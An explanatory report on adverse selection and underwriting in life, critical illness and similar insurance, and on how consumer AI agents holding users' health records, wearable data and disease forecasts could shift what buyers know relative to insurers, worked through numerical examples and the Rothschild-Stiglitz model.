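# Adverse selection and underwriting when consumer AI agents hold private health data

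## What is adverse selection, and how does underwriting limit it?

Adverse selection is the tendency of higher-risk people to buy more insurance than others at the same price, because they know something about their risk that the price does not reflect. Life insurers worried about it long before economists had a theory of it. Their main defence is underwriting, in which they assess an applicant's risk to decide whether to offer cover, at what price and on what terms.

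A consumer AI agent is software that holds a person's data, such as medical records, test results and smartwatch readings, and advises or acts for that person. It could matter to insurance because it may hold more information about its user's risk than the insurer does, or because its data may reach the insurer. Hardly anyone has observed either directly, so most of the evidence comes from related cases such as genetic testing, and applying it to AI agents is inference.

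The insurance at stake is mostly voluntary. Life insurance pays out on death, and critical illness insurance pays a lump sum on diagnosis of a listed disease. Disability insurance supports people who become too ill to work, and the version that replaces part of their earnings is called income protection in Britain and Australia. Long-term care insurance pays towards a nursing home or help at home.

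### Fair prices and pooling

Take a person with a 0.6% chance of falling seriously ill in the coming year, who would then need £50,000. Multiplying the two gives £300. This is the actuarially fair price: the expected claim, with nothing added for the insurer's costs or profit. Most people would rather pay £300 for certain than run even a small risk of losing £50,000, and would pay somewhat more than £300 to be rid of it. Einav and Finkelstein (2011), in *Selection in Insurance Markets*, write this as a sum:

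willingness to pay = expected claim + risk premium

The risk premium is the amount above the expected claim that the buyer would pay for certainty. An insurer can take on the risk more cheaply because claims become predictable in large numbers. Among 100,000 people who each have the same 0.6% chance of falling ill, independently of one another, about 600 will claim each year, and the number will be between roughly 550 and 650 in 19 years out of 20.

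Pooling means charging people of different risk the same price, so that lower risks subsidise higher ones. Suppose the fair price is £100 for some people and £500 for others, with an average of £300. People who don't yet know which price applies to them have good reason to like a single price of £300, because it costs the same on average and removes the uncertainty. Anyone who then learns that their own fair price is £100 has good reason to leave the pool.

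Actual prices are well above the fair price. In January 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's regulator, estimated that insurers pay out about 60% of premiums as claims on fixed-term life insurance, 49% on standalone critical illness cover and around 40% on income protection (Mortgage Solutions, *FCA rules out major intervention in pure protection*, 2026). Very roughly, a buyer of income protection pays £100 for £40 of claims. Much of the rest goes to commission, administration and profit. Low-risk people therefore have a reason not to buy, even if buyers know no more about their own risk than insurers do.

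### How a premium spiral works

Five hypothetical buyers are considering the same £50,000 policy. Each knows their own chance of claiming and would pay up to 30% more than their fair price. The insurer has no running costs and cannot tell the buyers apart.

| Buyer | Chance of a claim in a year | Fair price | Most the buyer will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.2% | £100 | £130 |
| Ben | 0.4% | £200 | £260 |
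| Cara | 0.6% | £300 | £390 |
| Dev | 0.8% | £400 | £520 |
| Eve | 1.0% | £500 | £650 |

The insurer starts by charging £300, the average fair price for all five. Ann and Ben decline. The three who buy have expected claims of £300, £400 and £500, so the insurer expects to lose £300 in total. The next year it charges £400, the average of their expected claims, and Cara leaves because that is £10 more than she will pay. Dev and Eve remain, with expected claims averaging £450, so the insurer raises the price to £450. Both stay, and the spiral stops.

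Three of the five now have no insurance, even though nobody lied and each of the three would have paid more than it costs to cover them. Their risk premiums are £30, £60 and £90, so the value lost is £180 a year.

How far the spiral runs depends on how much buyers will pay above their fair prices and how far apart those prices are. If the buyers would pay only 10% more, Dev's limit drops to £440 and he leaves too, leaving Eve alone at £500. If their fair prices instead lay between £280 and £320, the same 10% would keep all five in at £300. Einav and Finkelstein find more generally that adverse selection does little harm where hidden differences in risk are small or people strongly dislike risk. At the other extreme, the market can collapse because every price attracts buyers who cost more than they pay. The spiral starts because buyers know their own risk. Five people with these same chances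 who had no idea of them would each expect £300 of claims, and all five would buy.

The economist George Akerlof explained the logic of adverse selection in 1970 using the market for used cars, where sellers know the faults and buyers do not. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz later showed that insurers might sort customers by offering a cheaper policy with less cover, aimed at those at low risk. Einav and Finkelstein point to a real adverse selection spiral, which David Cutler and Sarah Reber documented in a health plan for Harvard University's employees. Other products may have failed at the start of such a spiral. Siegelman (2024), in *Risky Business*, a review of a book by Einav, Finkelstein and Ray Fisman, describes SafetyNet, which offered up to $9,000 on the loss of a job, and WedLock, which covered the cost of divorce. SafetyNet made customers wait six months before cover began,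 and WedLock made them wait four years. Both failed, probably because customers could foresee a job loss or divorce even further ahead, though Siegelman grants that nobody has proved this.

Most real buyers are much less calculating than the five buyers. According to the FCA's *Pure Protection Market Study* (2026), 58% of people in the UK hold none of these products, and 59% of that group have never considered whether they need any. People who have never thought about life insurance have not used private knowledge to decide against it.

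### Moral hazard and advantageous selection

Insured people may have higher costs than uninsured people because of adverse selection, which affects who buys insurance, or because of moral hazard, a change in behaviour that comes from having it. A person with cover has less reason to avoid a loss, or more reason to use services that somebody else will pay for. Claims data alone cannot separate the two because, as Einav and Finkelstein show, either can produce the same gap in costs between people with more cover and people with less. The distinction matters for policy because a government can sometimes repair a market that suffers from adverse selection but usually has no advantage over private insurers in dealing with moral hazard.

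Selection can also be advantageous, meaning that lower-risk people buy more insurance, often because the caution that leads them to buy it also lowers their risk. In 2006, Amy Finkelstein and Kathleen McGarry found this pattern in American long-term care insurance. More cautious people took more care of their health, were less likely to enter a nursing home and were more likely to own a policy. Hanming Fang and colleagues found a similar pattern in private insurance that tops up Medicare, the US public scheme for older people, and traced it to cognitive ability. When advantageous selection offsets adverse selection or moral hazard, researchers may find no link between cover and claims. The absence of visible adverse selection is therefore weak evidence that buyers have no private information about their risk.

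### What happens to an application

If the insurer in the example could see everyone's chance of claiming, it would charge each buyer their own fair price. All five would buy, and the spiral would never start. But Eve would pay £500 instead of £300. Underwriting limits adverse selection by reducing pooling, and the more finely the insurer sorts buyers by risk, the less pooling remains.

An application starts with questions, and the Australian Treasury's *Use of genetic testing results in life insurance underwriting* (2023) lists the main topics: medical history, age, smoking, occupation, family history, lifestyle and pastimes. If an answer is false, the insurer may be able to reduce or refuse a claim or cancel the policy, depending on the country's law and how much the applicant was to blame.

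Some applicants also have a medical examination. In the US, according to USAA's *Understanding life insurance medical exam*, the exam usually takes less than half an hour and the insurer usually pays for it. The examiner may measure height, weight, pulse and blood pressure, take blood and urine samples, and sometimes record the heart's electrical activity. The results can reveal raised blood sugar, HIV or heart disease that the applicant did not mention or know about.

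The insurer then checks the applicant's answers against records. Thrivent's *How life insurance underwriting works*, a guide from a US insurer, mentions medical history, prescriptions, earlier life insurance applications, driving history and a consumer score. In accelerated underwriting, healthy applicants, usually between 18 and 60, may skip the medical examination if these records suggest a low risk.

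From this information, the underwriter estimates the applicant's life expectancy and assigns a risk class, a group of applicants whom the insurer treats as equal risks and charges the same rate. Guardian Life, another US insurer, says the whole process takes between 24 hours and six weeks. Insurers told the FCA that critical illness and income protection need more elaborate criteria than some other products because the underwriter must assess the risk of illness as well as the risk of death.

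The insurer bases its offer on the applicant's risk class. People in good health get lower premiums or fewer exclusions, as the FCA's *Structure of the UK pure protection market for retail customers* (2025) describes, while people with existing conditions pay more, have fewer products to choose from and may have the condition excluded from their cover. Insurers refuse some applicants altogether. Siegelman finds this odd on its face, since an insurer that knew an applicant's risk could charge a high enough price to cover it. Refusal makes more sense if the insurer fears that, among people with a given condition, those who accept a high price know they are in worse health than their records suggest.

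Within a risk class the insurer is still pooling, and adverse selection can still work on whatever the underwriter missed. Nor does finer sorting always get more people insured. Einav and Finkelstein give an example with three types of customer:

| Share of customers | Expected claim | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 30 |
| 60% | 5 | 20 |
| 30% | 4 | 7.5 |

At a single break-even price of 6.2, everybody buys. Now suppose the middle group are all women, the low-risk and high-risk groups are all men, and the insurer starts to price by sex. Women pay 5 and all stay in. The break-even price for men rises to 8, and the low-risk men, who will pay no more than 7.5, drop out. The men's price rises because the women no longer help to subsidise the high-risk men, which leaves the low-risk men to do so alone.

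According to the Australian Treasury, once a policy starts, an Australian life insurer cannot cancel or change an individual's cover while that person keeps paying, though it can generally raise premiums across the pool if claims are higher than expected. Health information therefore matters most when someone applies. This suggests that an AI agent's later forecast of cancer could not raise its user's own premium on such a policy, but a forecast of long good health might persuade the user to drop it.

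Some insurers ask few or no health questions and protect themselves in other ways. NerdWallet's *Behind the Scenes*, a US consumer guide, describes "simplified issue" policies, which replace the medical examination with a questionnaire and typically cost more, and "guaranteed issue" policies, which ask no health questions but are expensive and pay only small sums. The British equivalent of guaranteed issue is the guaranteed-acceptance plan for people over 50. If the customer dies in the first 12 or 24 months, most insurers refund the premiums instead of paying the full benefit, so the plan is a poor purchase for somebody who expects to die within the year.

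### Where insurers may underwrite

Whether an insurer may do any of this depends on the product and the country.

| Individually bought cover | US | UK | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance | No | Yes | No |
| Life | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Critical illness ("trauma" in Australia) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disability and income protection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long-term care | Yes | Hardly sold | Hardly sold |

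American insurers that sell health coverage to individuals and small employers must accept every applicant and follow a form of community rating, a legal rule that they charge everyone in an area or group the same price regardless of health. Under the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, premiums may vary only with family size, area, age (by at most 3 to 1 among adults) and tobacco use (by at most 1.5 to 1). These rules generally don't cover disability, critical illness and long-term care policies, which insurers underwrite much as they do life insurance.

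Australia makes nearly the same distinction. Under the Private Health Insurance Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026), health insurers must cover anyone who asks and may not discriminate by illness, by how often a person needs treatment or by past benefits. They may consider age only in limited ways, such as charging a higher premium to people who put off buying hospital cover. Life, disability, trauma and income protection policies, by contrast, are risk-rated, meaning that the price depends on the individual's risk. An exception is the default cover that comes with an employer or a superannuation fund (Australia's workplace pension), which insurers do not underwrite person by person. Since 8 October 2026, it has been an offence for life insurers to seek or use protected genetic information in underwriting, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke*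 (2026).

In Britain, private health insurance supplements the National Health Service. The British Medical Association's *Guide for patients thinking of taking out private medical insurance* says insurers can ask for a full medical history and, with the patient's consent, contact the doctor. *Full Medical Underwriting Or Moratorium Health Insurance?*, by the broker Drewberry, says a moratorium is more common. Under a moratorium, the insurer excludes most conditions from about the past five years and may reconsider an exclusion once the policyholder has gone two years without symptoms that needed advice, medication or treatment.

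These rules determine where an AI agent's private data can matter. In life, critical illness, disability and long-term care insurance, the user may know something the price doesn't reflect, and data that reach the insurer may lead to a higher price or a refusal. Community-rated health insurers are not allowed to use a leaked diagnosis to set the premium, but a user who expects an operation can still choose a more generous plan. These markets therefore need other defences, such as a duty to buy insurance or payments between insurers to even out their risks. Plans that ask no health questions are open to hidden knowledge by design. For example, an AI agent that expected its user to die in three years rather than one could recommend an over-50s plan, because the waiting period would end before the user died.

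## What do consumer AI agents know about their users' health?

An underwriter can also get much of the health information that an AI agent holds about its user. Adverse selection depends on how much the agent can tell its user that the underwriter cannot find out.

### The products in late 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a separate space inside its chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, users could connect medical records from American providers, Apple Health (the iPhone's store of health and fitness data) and wellness apps such as MyFitnessPal.

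In July OpenAI began opening the feature to all adult users in the US, including those with free accounts, and renamed it Health in ChatGPT. It also stopped confining the feature to a separate space. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 70% of early testers' health conversations had taken place elsewhere in ChatGPT. With the user's permission, ChatGPT can now draw on connected records in any conversation, including those about other subjects, such as restaurants.

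Users could also ask about insurance. HT World's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* (2026) quotes OpenAI's offer to explain "the tradeoffs of different insurance options based on your healthcare patterns". This seems to refer to health plans, which American insurers aren't allowed to price by health. But a user with the same records connected could ask the same question about life or disability cover.

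In September OpenAI launched personal agents called dots, which work around the clock and often act without waiting for a request. Each dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement. In mid-November, Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026) reported plans to bring Health to dots and to more devices. Within a week, Health had reached Android phones (Schwartz, *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android*, adds that dots can use connected health data to offer reminders and suggestions, though only in the US.

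On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* suggests having a dot notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal. A dot that did the same for a life insurance premium could have access to its user's medical record while comparing prices.

Other companies have built similar products. In January 2026 Anthropic let paying American users of Claude connect medical records and laboratory results, and began adding connections to Apple Health and its Android counterpart, Health Connect. The same month, Amazon released an assistant for members of One Medical, its chain of clinics, which could read their records and book appointments. Microsoft followed in March with Copilot Health, which combines medical records, laboratory tests and wearable data. Google began testing a health coach for Fitbit users in October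 2025, and later announced that they would be able to link their medical records. Apple's Health app has stored records from American hospitals since 2018 and now supplies data to other companies' agents.

Many people ask ChatGPT about health, but far fewer are likely to have an agent that holds their full medical record. In January, Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) put the number of people who consult ChatGPT about health at more than 40 million a day, and Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* gave OpenAI's count of more than 230 million a week. By July, OpenAI's weekly figure was above 300 million. Among Americans who use AI for health information, 84% use ChatGPT and 49% use Google's Gemini, according to a January survey in EMARKETER's *OpenAI's broader 'Health in ChatGPT' rollout tests consumer trust in AI*. These figures count people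 who ask questions, and someone who asks about a sore throat may not have connected any health data.

### How records reach an agent, and what stays missing

US federal rules require most electronic record systems to let patients send their data to an app they choose. The user picks a hospital or clinic, signs in to its patient portal and agrees to share. The portal sends the record through a standard interface called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which labels each diagnosis, prescription and test result so other software can read it. The health data company b.well runs the network that links ChatGPT to these providers (b.well, 2026).

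According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, wearables such as a Garmin watch, Oura ring or WHOOP band pass their data to Apple Health, where ChatGPT reads it. Some measures that the manufacturer calculates, such as a sleep score, may not transfer.

Users can also upload documents or describe their health in conversation. ChatGPT invites them to add family history and any conditions missing from their records, and it can save memories from conversations about health. It cannot add any of this to the doctor's record. If a user mentions dizzy spells only to ChatGPT, an insurer that later requests the medical file will not find them there and would have to ask the applicant.

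The agent's health information can be incomplete or out of date. Some clinics don't connect to the agent, and a medication list may include drugs the patient stopped taking long ago. OpenAI intends for users to connect their own records, so the agent usually learns that a user's mother had breast cancer only if the user mentions it. ChatGPT users outside the US cannot yet connect records and must upload or describe them.

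OpenAI has also changed when ChatGPT asks permission to use the data. In July, ChatGPT asked by default before using connected health information. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general setting for connected apps, which defaults to "Allow low-risk actions". That setting appears to let ChatGPT read the data without asking each time.

### What the user learns from the agent

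Users already know some of the health information their agents hold, such as a diabetes diagnosis. Applicants knew about their own diagnoses long before chatbots existed. An agent that repeats such facts doesn't add to the user's private information, though it may make the user more likely to act on it.

An agent can also combine facts scattered across a user's records. Suppose three clinics test a man's kidney function over six years. Each result is within the normal range but worse than the one before. No doctor has seen all three, and the man has never compared them. The agent can compare them and find a decline he didn't know about, using only his own records.

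OpenAI gives similar examples. ChatGPT organized the diagnoses, scans and surgery notes of Blake, an early user, into a clear timeline. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) reports a story from Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive. After a hospital doctor prescribed her an antibiotic, ChatGPT, which had her records, warned that the drug could bring back a serious infection from years earlier. The company chose these anecdotes, so they show that an agent can connect old facts but not how often it does so correctly. ChatGPT can also send an update without being asked when a new record arrives or a trend appears in the user's Apple Health data.

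Forecasts can give users information they could not work out from their own records. The man with the declining kidney results could have spotted the trend with pen and paper, but he could not have worked out his chance of a stroke in the next ten years, because that estimate requires data on what happened to thousands of people like him.

### How well can models forecast disease?

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung, Gaurav et al., 2025) describes Delphi-2M, one of the broadest forecasting models, which covers more than 1,000 diseases. It adapts the design of GPT-2, an early language model, to predict diagnoses rather than words. The model takes a person's past diagnoses and their age at each one, along with their sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking, and predicts the next diagnosis and the time until it happens. By repeating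 this step, it can simulate a person's health for up to 20 years. The researchers trained it on data from about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a long-running British health study.

Delphi-2M's accuracy was measured by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to someone who goes on to develop a disease than to someone of the same sex and similar age who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. Delphi-2M averaged about 0.76 across diseases, falling to about 0.70 for forecasts ten years ahead. Without retraining, it averaged about 0.67 on the records of 1.9 million people in Denmark.

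The longer forecast matters more for insurance because a life or critical illness policy may run for decades. Delphi-2M's accuracy also varies widely between diseases. It predicted diabetes less well than a single blood marker of sugar levels, which an insurer can measure itself if it takes a blood sample.

Later models use far more data. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025), trained a similar model on the records of 118 million patients. On 78 tasks, including predicting diagnoses and the course of a disease, it generally matched or beat models built specifically for each task.

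Sleep recordings can also help predict disease and death. *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction* (Thapa et al., 2026) describes SleepFM, a model trained on 585,000 hours of recordings from about 65,000 people. Using a single night of recordings, SleepFM achieved a C-index of 0.85 for dementia, 0.84 for death from any cause and 0.81 for heart attack. The C-index is a measure of accuracy that resembles the AUC but also accounts for when people fall ill. These recordings came from sleep laboratories, where sensors track brain waves, breathing and muscle activity. A watch captures much less, so we can't infer much from these scores about what an agent could forecast from ordinary wearable data.

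Most people use general language models, whose forecasts have been tested less. *Health-LLM* (Kim, Xu, McDuff and colleagues, 2024) tested how well several models could estimate measures such as stress, fatigue and sleep quality from wearable data. A small model with extra training on these tasks often matched or beat much larger ones. The models are now old, and the tasks concern a person's present condition more than disease years ahead. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 models outperformed GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a test of difficult health tasks. OpenAI's health evaluations grade responses against physicians' criteria, so a model could do very well on them without being able to predict who will have a heart attack.

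### What can the agent add to the underwriter's information?

An accurate forecast gives the user no advantage if the insurer can make the same one. The relevant quantity is a difference:

agent's advantage = expected claim given everything the agent and the underwriter know − expected claim given what the underwriter knows

Suppose an insurer puts 1,000 applicants in the same risk class, with an average 0.6% chance of claiming £50,000 in a year. The fair price for the class is £300. An agent with extra information finds that 750 of them have a 0.4% chance and 250 have a 1.2% chance. The fair prices for the two groups are £200 and £600, so the advantage is −£100 for the first group and +£300 for the second.

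Within this risk class, the agent's forecast would have an AUC of only about 0.63. So a forecast that looks mediocre to a doctor can still separate people whose fair premiums differ by a factor of three. But even a forecast with an AUC of 0.76 gives the user no advantage over the insurer if all its accuracy comes from facts the insurer already used to set the premium.

Delphi-2M predicts disease risk from inputs that include past diagnoses, weight, smoking and drinking, all of which underwriters routinely ask about. An agent that ran such a model on the user's medical record might still have an advantage if the insurer sorted applicants crudely, but the insurer could remove that advantage by running a similar model on the same record.

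The advantage is likely to be larger where the agent has different data. The last column of this table is inference.

| What the agent holds | What an underwriter can obtain | Likely advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses and prescriptions | Usually the same records, with consent | Small |
| Weight, smoking and family history | Answers on the form, and sometimes an examination | Small if the answers are true |
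| Blood tests the user paid for | Answers on the form, and sometimes its own blood test | Large if there is no examination |
| Months of heart rate, sleep and movement | Rarely anything comparable | Possibly large |
| Symptoms mentioned only in conversation | Whatever the applicant answers when asked | Possibly large |

ChatGPT already connects to Function Health, which sells panels of blood tests directly to consumers. A worrying result may never reach the user's doctor, so it may not appear in the records an insurer checks. Polygenic indexes, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict disease risk, could be another source of private knowledge.

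There is some evidence that movement data improve on predictions from ordinary risk factors alone. In *The Predictive Performance of Objective Measures of Physical Activity* (2020), Smirnova, Leroux, Cao and colleagues studied about 3,000 Americans aged 50 or older who had worn a movement sensor for a week. Predictors such as age, smoking and existing disease gave an AUC of 0.798 for death within five years, and adding the sensor data raised it to 0.838. This gain is closer to a measure of an agent's advantage than Delphi-2M's overall accuracy is, but some participants probably moved little because they were already seriously ill. The gain could be smaller among the younger, healthier people who buy most life insurance.

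In September 2025 Apple introduced an Apple Watch alert for possible high blood pressure, based on 30 days of readings from the optical sensor. In Apple's validation study, it flagged about 41% of people with high blood pressure and wrongly flagged about 8% of those without it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users have undiagnosed high blood pressure and the rest don't have the condition. The watch would alert 41 of the 100 and 72 of the 900 without it, so an alert would raise a user's chance of having high blood pressure from 10% to about 36%. How much a sensor like this adds to what an insurer already knows also depends on how the insurer underwrites.

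An alert is a weak signal that adds almost nothing when underwriting includes an examination, because an examiner with a blood pressure cuff would learn more in a few minutes. But accelerated underwriting skips the examination, and an alert that the user never mentioned to a doctor would not be in the records. In that case, the alert could be valuable private knowledge.

### When the forecast is wrong

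In January 2026 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the Washington Post, gave ChatGPT Health a decade of Apple Watch data and asked it to grade his heart health. It gave him an F. His doctor disagreed, and thought his risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for another test to prove it. When Fowler repeated the question several times, the grade varied between F and B.

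This is one person's experience with a model that OpenAI has since replaced, and newer models may be more consistent. But a user who asks only once and gets an F can't tell how unstable the grade is, and may rush to buy critical illness cover.

A false alarm of this kind does not cause adverse selection. If the user's true risk is average, so is their expected claim, and an insurer charging the fair price for average risk expects no loss. People who buy because of false alarms make the pool safer than if only correctly warned people joined. False reassurance does more harm to the user. If someone of average risk drops their life insurance because of an overly optimistic forecast, the pool's average cost doesn't change, but their family has no cover if they die.

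A false alarm can still harm the user. Premiums are well above the actuarially fair price, so a frightened user may pay a lot for cover they would not otherwise have wanted. If the user sees a doctor before applying, the visit may leave a referral in the medical record. Insurers often ask whether an applicant is waiting for tests and may postpone a decision until the results arrive, so a false alarm could delay cover for a healthy person.

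Mistakes by a popular agent may also be less random than people's own misjudgements, because millions of users can rely on the same model. If it underestimates the risk of a particular disease, many of them could drop the same kind of cover at once.

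## What happens to an insurance market when buyers learn their own risk?

If an AI agent's forecasts are accurate, some users will learn that they are safer than their premium implies, and others that they are riskier. In the premium spiral that drove out Ann, Ben and Cara, the insurer sold a single £50,000 policy and could change only its price. Real insurers can also limit how much cover they sell. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) models how insurers compete when they can set both price and amount of cover, and much of the later theory builds on it.

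This market is imaginary, but it helps distinguish the harm caused by people learning their risk from the harm caused by insurers not knowing what those people have learned.

### Two types of buyer

All buyers have the same wealth and face the same possible loss, but some are more likely to suffer it. Buyers know their own risk. Insurers know how many buyers are at each risk level but can't tell which buyers are which. Any insurer may enter the market, so competition pushes expected profits to zero.

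Each policy fixes both a premium and an amount of cover, and each buyer may hold only one policy. A set of policies is in equilibrium if none of them loses money and no insurer could make a profit by adding another.

Suppose every buyer has wealth of 100 (in thousands of pounds) and might lose 64. Low-risk buyers make up 80% of the market and have a 10% chance of the loss. The other 20% are high-risk and have a 30% chance. The fair price of full cover is 6.4 for a low-risk buyer and 19.2 for a high-risk one, and the average across all buyers is 8.96.

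To compare gambles with certainties, economists give each level of wealth a utility and assume that people choose whatever has the highest expected utility. In this example utility is the square root of wealth, which makes the buyers mildly averse to risk. For a low-risk buyer with no insurance:

expected utility = 0.9 × √100 + 0.1 × √36 = 9.6

This buyer would be as happy with a guaranteed 92.16 (9.6²) as with going uninsured, and economists call that amount the certainty equivalent. Full cover at the fair price would leave them with 93.60, so insurance is worth 1.44 to them. A high-risk buyer has a certainty equivalent of 77.44 and would have 80.80 with full cover at the fair price.

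### Why a shared policy does not last

Suppose insurers sell everyone full cover for 8.96, which leaves each buyer with 91.04. A rival then offers cover of 40 for a premium of 4.5. Low-risk buyers switch because they find this as good as having 92.94 for certain, while high-risk buyers stay because the same offer is worth 87.94 to them. The rival expects to pay 4 in claims per customer and keep 0.5. The original insurers now collect 8.96 from each remaining customer and pay an average of 19.2 in claims.

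With these numbers, the low-risk buyers would leave even without a rival, because they value being uninsured at 92.16. But Rothschild and Stiglitz show that a rival to any shared policy can attract the low-risk buyers alone by offering slightly less cover at a lower premium. This works because a low-risk buyer will give up more cover than a high-risk buyer will for the same saving in premium.

Insurers can't solve this by offering each type full cover at its own fair price either, because high-risk buyers would buy the low-risk policy. Everyone would then pay 6.4, and insurers would lose an average of 2.56 per customer.

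The low-risk policy must therefore meet the self-selection constraint, which requires high-risk buyers to like their own policy at least as much as the low-risk one. Their own policy gives them full cover and leaves them with 80.80 for certain. The table below shows how both types value different amounts of cover at the low-risk price of 0.1 per unit.

| Cover | Premium | Value to a low-risk buyer | Value to a high-risk buyer |
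|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 92.16 | 77.44 |
| 10.7 | 1.07 | 92.68 | 80.80 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 93.01 | 83.43 |
| 64 | 6.40 | 93.60 | 93.60 |

Low-risk buyers would like more than 10.7 of cover, but any larger policy would bring in the high-risk buyers too. The exact limit, q, solves this equation:

0.7 × √(100 − 0.1q) + 0.3 × √(36 + 0.9q) = √80.8

High-risk buyers get full insurance at a high price, while low-risk buyers can insure only a sixth of their possible loss. This limit leaves each low-risk buyer 0.92 worse off without benefiting high-risk buyers. Rothschild and Stiglitz note that if high-risk buyers disclosed their risk, low-risk buyers would gain and nobody would lose.

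A waiting period can sort buyers in a similar way, according to *Adverse Selection in Insurance Contracting* (Dionne, Fombaron and Doherty, 2012), a survey of the theory. The waiting periods in over-50s plans fit this description. But partial cover in a real market is weak evidence for the model. According to the survey, people also choose it whenever insurers add their running costs to the price, even if nobody is hiding anything.

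The rule of one policy per buyer is important because, without it, a high-risk buyer could buy the low-risk policy from six insurers and have full cover for about 6.4, and those insurers would lose money. If insurers can't track a buyer's total cover, they can compete only on the price per unit of cover. In the example, that price would rise to 0.3 and low-risk buyers would buy no cover.

Life insurance is closer to this second case, because people can hold several policies. American life insurers check earlier applications, which should catch some buyers who stack policies. But limits on cover could become harder to enforce if an agent can fill in six applications as easily as one.

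### When no set of policies is stable

Now suppose only 5% of buyers are high-risk. The average fair price of full cover falls to 7.04. An insurer could sell everyone full cover for 7.2, leaving them with 92.80. Both types prefer this to their separate policies, which are worth 92.68 to low-risk buyers and 80.80 to high-risk buyers, and the insurer makes a profit. So the separate policies can't be an equilibrium.

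But the shared policy isn't stable either. A rival could offer cover of 50 for 5.2, which low-risk buyers value at 93.35 and high-risk buyers at 90.48. The low-risk buyers would switch, and the shared policy would lose money. Whatever insurers offer, some insurer has a reason to offer something else. In the example, this happens whenever fewer than about 10% of buyers are high-risk.

Charles Wilson replied that insurers would look further ahead. Once low-risk customers left the shared policy, it would close, its high-risk customers would move to the rival's policy, and the rival would lose money too. A rival that foresaw this would not enter. With 5% high-risk buyers, the market would then settle on a shared policy that covered about 46 of the 64. Rothschild and Stiglitz found the idea appealing but odd, because insurers in it react to a newcomer by dropping policies and never by adding them.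 They also doubted that a single firm in a competitive market would consider such reactions.

Hajime Miyazaki and Michael Spence allowed an insurer to subsidise one policy with profits from another. If 10% of buyers were high-risk, the insurer could charge each low-risk buyer an extra 0.11 and cut each high-risk buyer's premium by 1. High-risk buyers would then have less reason to pose as low-risk, so the insurer could raise low-risk cover from 10.7 to 14.5 without attracting them. Both types of buyer would be better off. If 20% were high-risk, the subsidy would cost low-risk buyers more than the extra cover was worth to them, so the original pair of policies would remain.

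These disputes matter for AI agents because the agents' forecasts will often be weak. Suppose a forecast splits the same market into 80% of buyers with a 13% chance of loss and 20% with an 18% chance. Separate policies would leave the lower-risk group with 90.93, less than the 91.04 everyone would have from full cover at the average price. Rothschild and Stiglitz's model then has no equilibrium. In Wilson's account, insurers would keep everyone in one policy but reduce its cover to about 49. Weak forecasts may therefore do modest damage, though the theory is least settled for such cases.

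Forecasts also place people on a continuous scale, and Rothschild and Stiglitz report that their equilibrium never exists in that case. Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017) built a model of competition to deal with this problem, and it also allows buyers to differ in more than their risk, as real buyers do. In the two-type equilibrium, the policies are the same whether 20% or 60% of buyers are high-risk. When buyers also differ in their attitudes to risk, as in Farinha Luz, Gottardi and Moreira's *Risk Classification in Insurance Markets with Risk and Preference Heterogeneity*, the policies depend on that share.

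### What learning costs, and who has to know

The last column of this table shows the effect of knowledge on the market from the position of a person who does not yet know their type and has an 80% chance of being low-risk. It gives the guaranteed wealth that person would accept in place of each situation.

| Who knows the buyers' types | Low-risk buyer | High-risk buyer | Before learning one's type |
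|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 91.04 | 91.04 | 91.04 |
| Buyers and insurers | 93.60 | 80.80 | 90.96 |
| Only buyers | 92.68 | 80.80 | 90.24 |

When nobody knows, there is no adverse selection and everyone pays 8.96 for full cover.

When everyone knows, each type buys full cover at its own fair price. Average wealth is still 91.04, but a person who hasn't yet learned their type now faces a gamble over the premium:

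0.8 × √93.6 + 0.2 × √80.8 = 9.5375, and 9.5375² = 90.96

The loss of 0.08 comes from reclassification risk, the risk that new information about a person's health will raise their premium. Buyers are fully insured against the event their policy covers, but not against learning that it is likely to happen to them.

Economists often call this the Hirshleifer effect, after Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). He imagined people who own identical claims to next year's corn, which will be plentiful or scarce depending on the weather. Someone who secretly learns the weather in advance can profit by selling claims that will prove worthless and buying ones that will pay out. If everyone learns it at once, prices adjust immediately and everyone ends up with the same corn as before, so the community gains nothing from the news.

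Public news can even do harm if people own different claims and have not yet traded, because it makes some of them richer and others poorer before they can share the risk. Hirshleifer concluded that such a community would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet. The news does not do this harm if people have already traded to protect themselves. The insurance equivalent is buying a long-term policy before seeing the forecast.

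When only buyers know their types, the figure falls by a further 0.72, to 90.24. The whole drop comes from the limit on low-risk buyers' cover, which takes them from 93.60 to 92.68. High-risk buyers have 80.80 whether or not insurers can identify them. If the units are thousands of pounds, reclassification risk costs the average person about £75 and hidden knowledge another £720.

Without any insurance, a person who doesn't know their type would be at 89.11. Insurance is therefore worth 1.93 when nobody knows their type, and private knowledge removes about two-fifths of that value. If insurers could compete only on price per unit, low-risk buyers would drop out, the person would be at 89.83, and more than three-fifths of the value would be lost.

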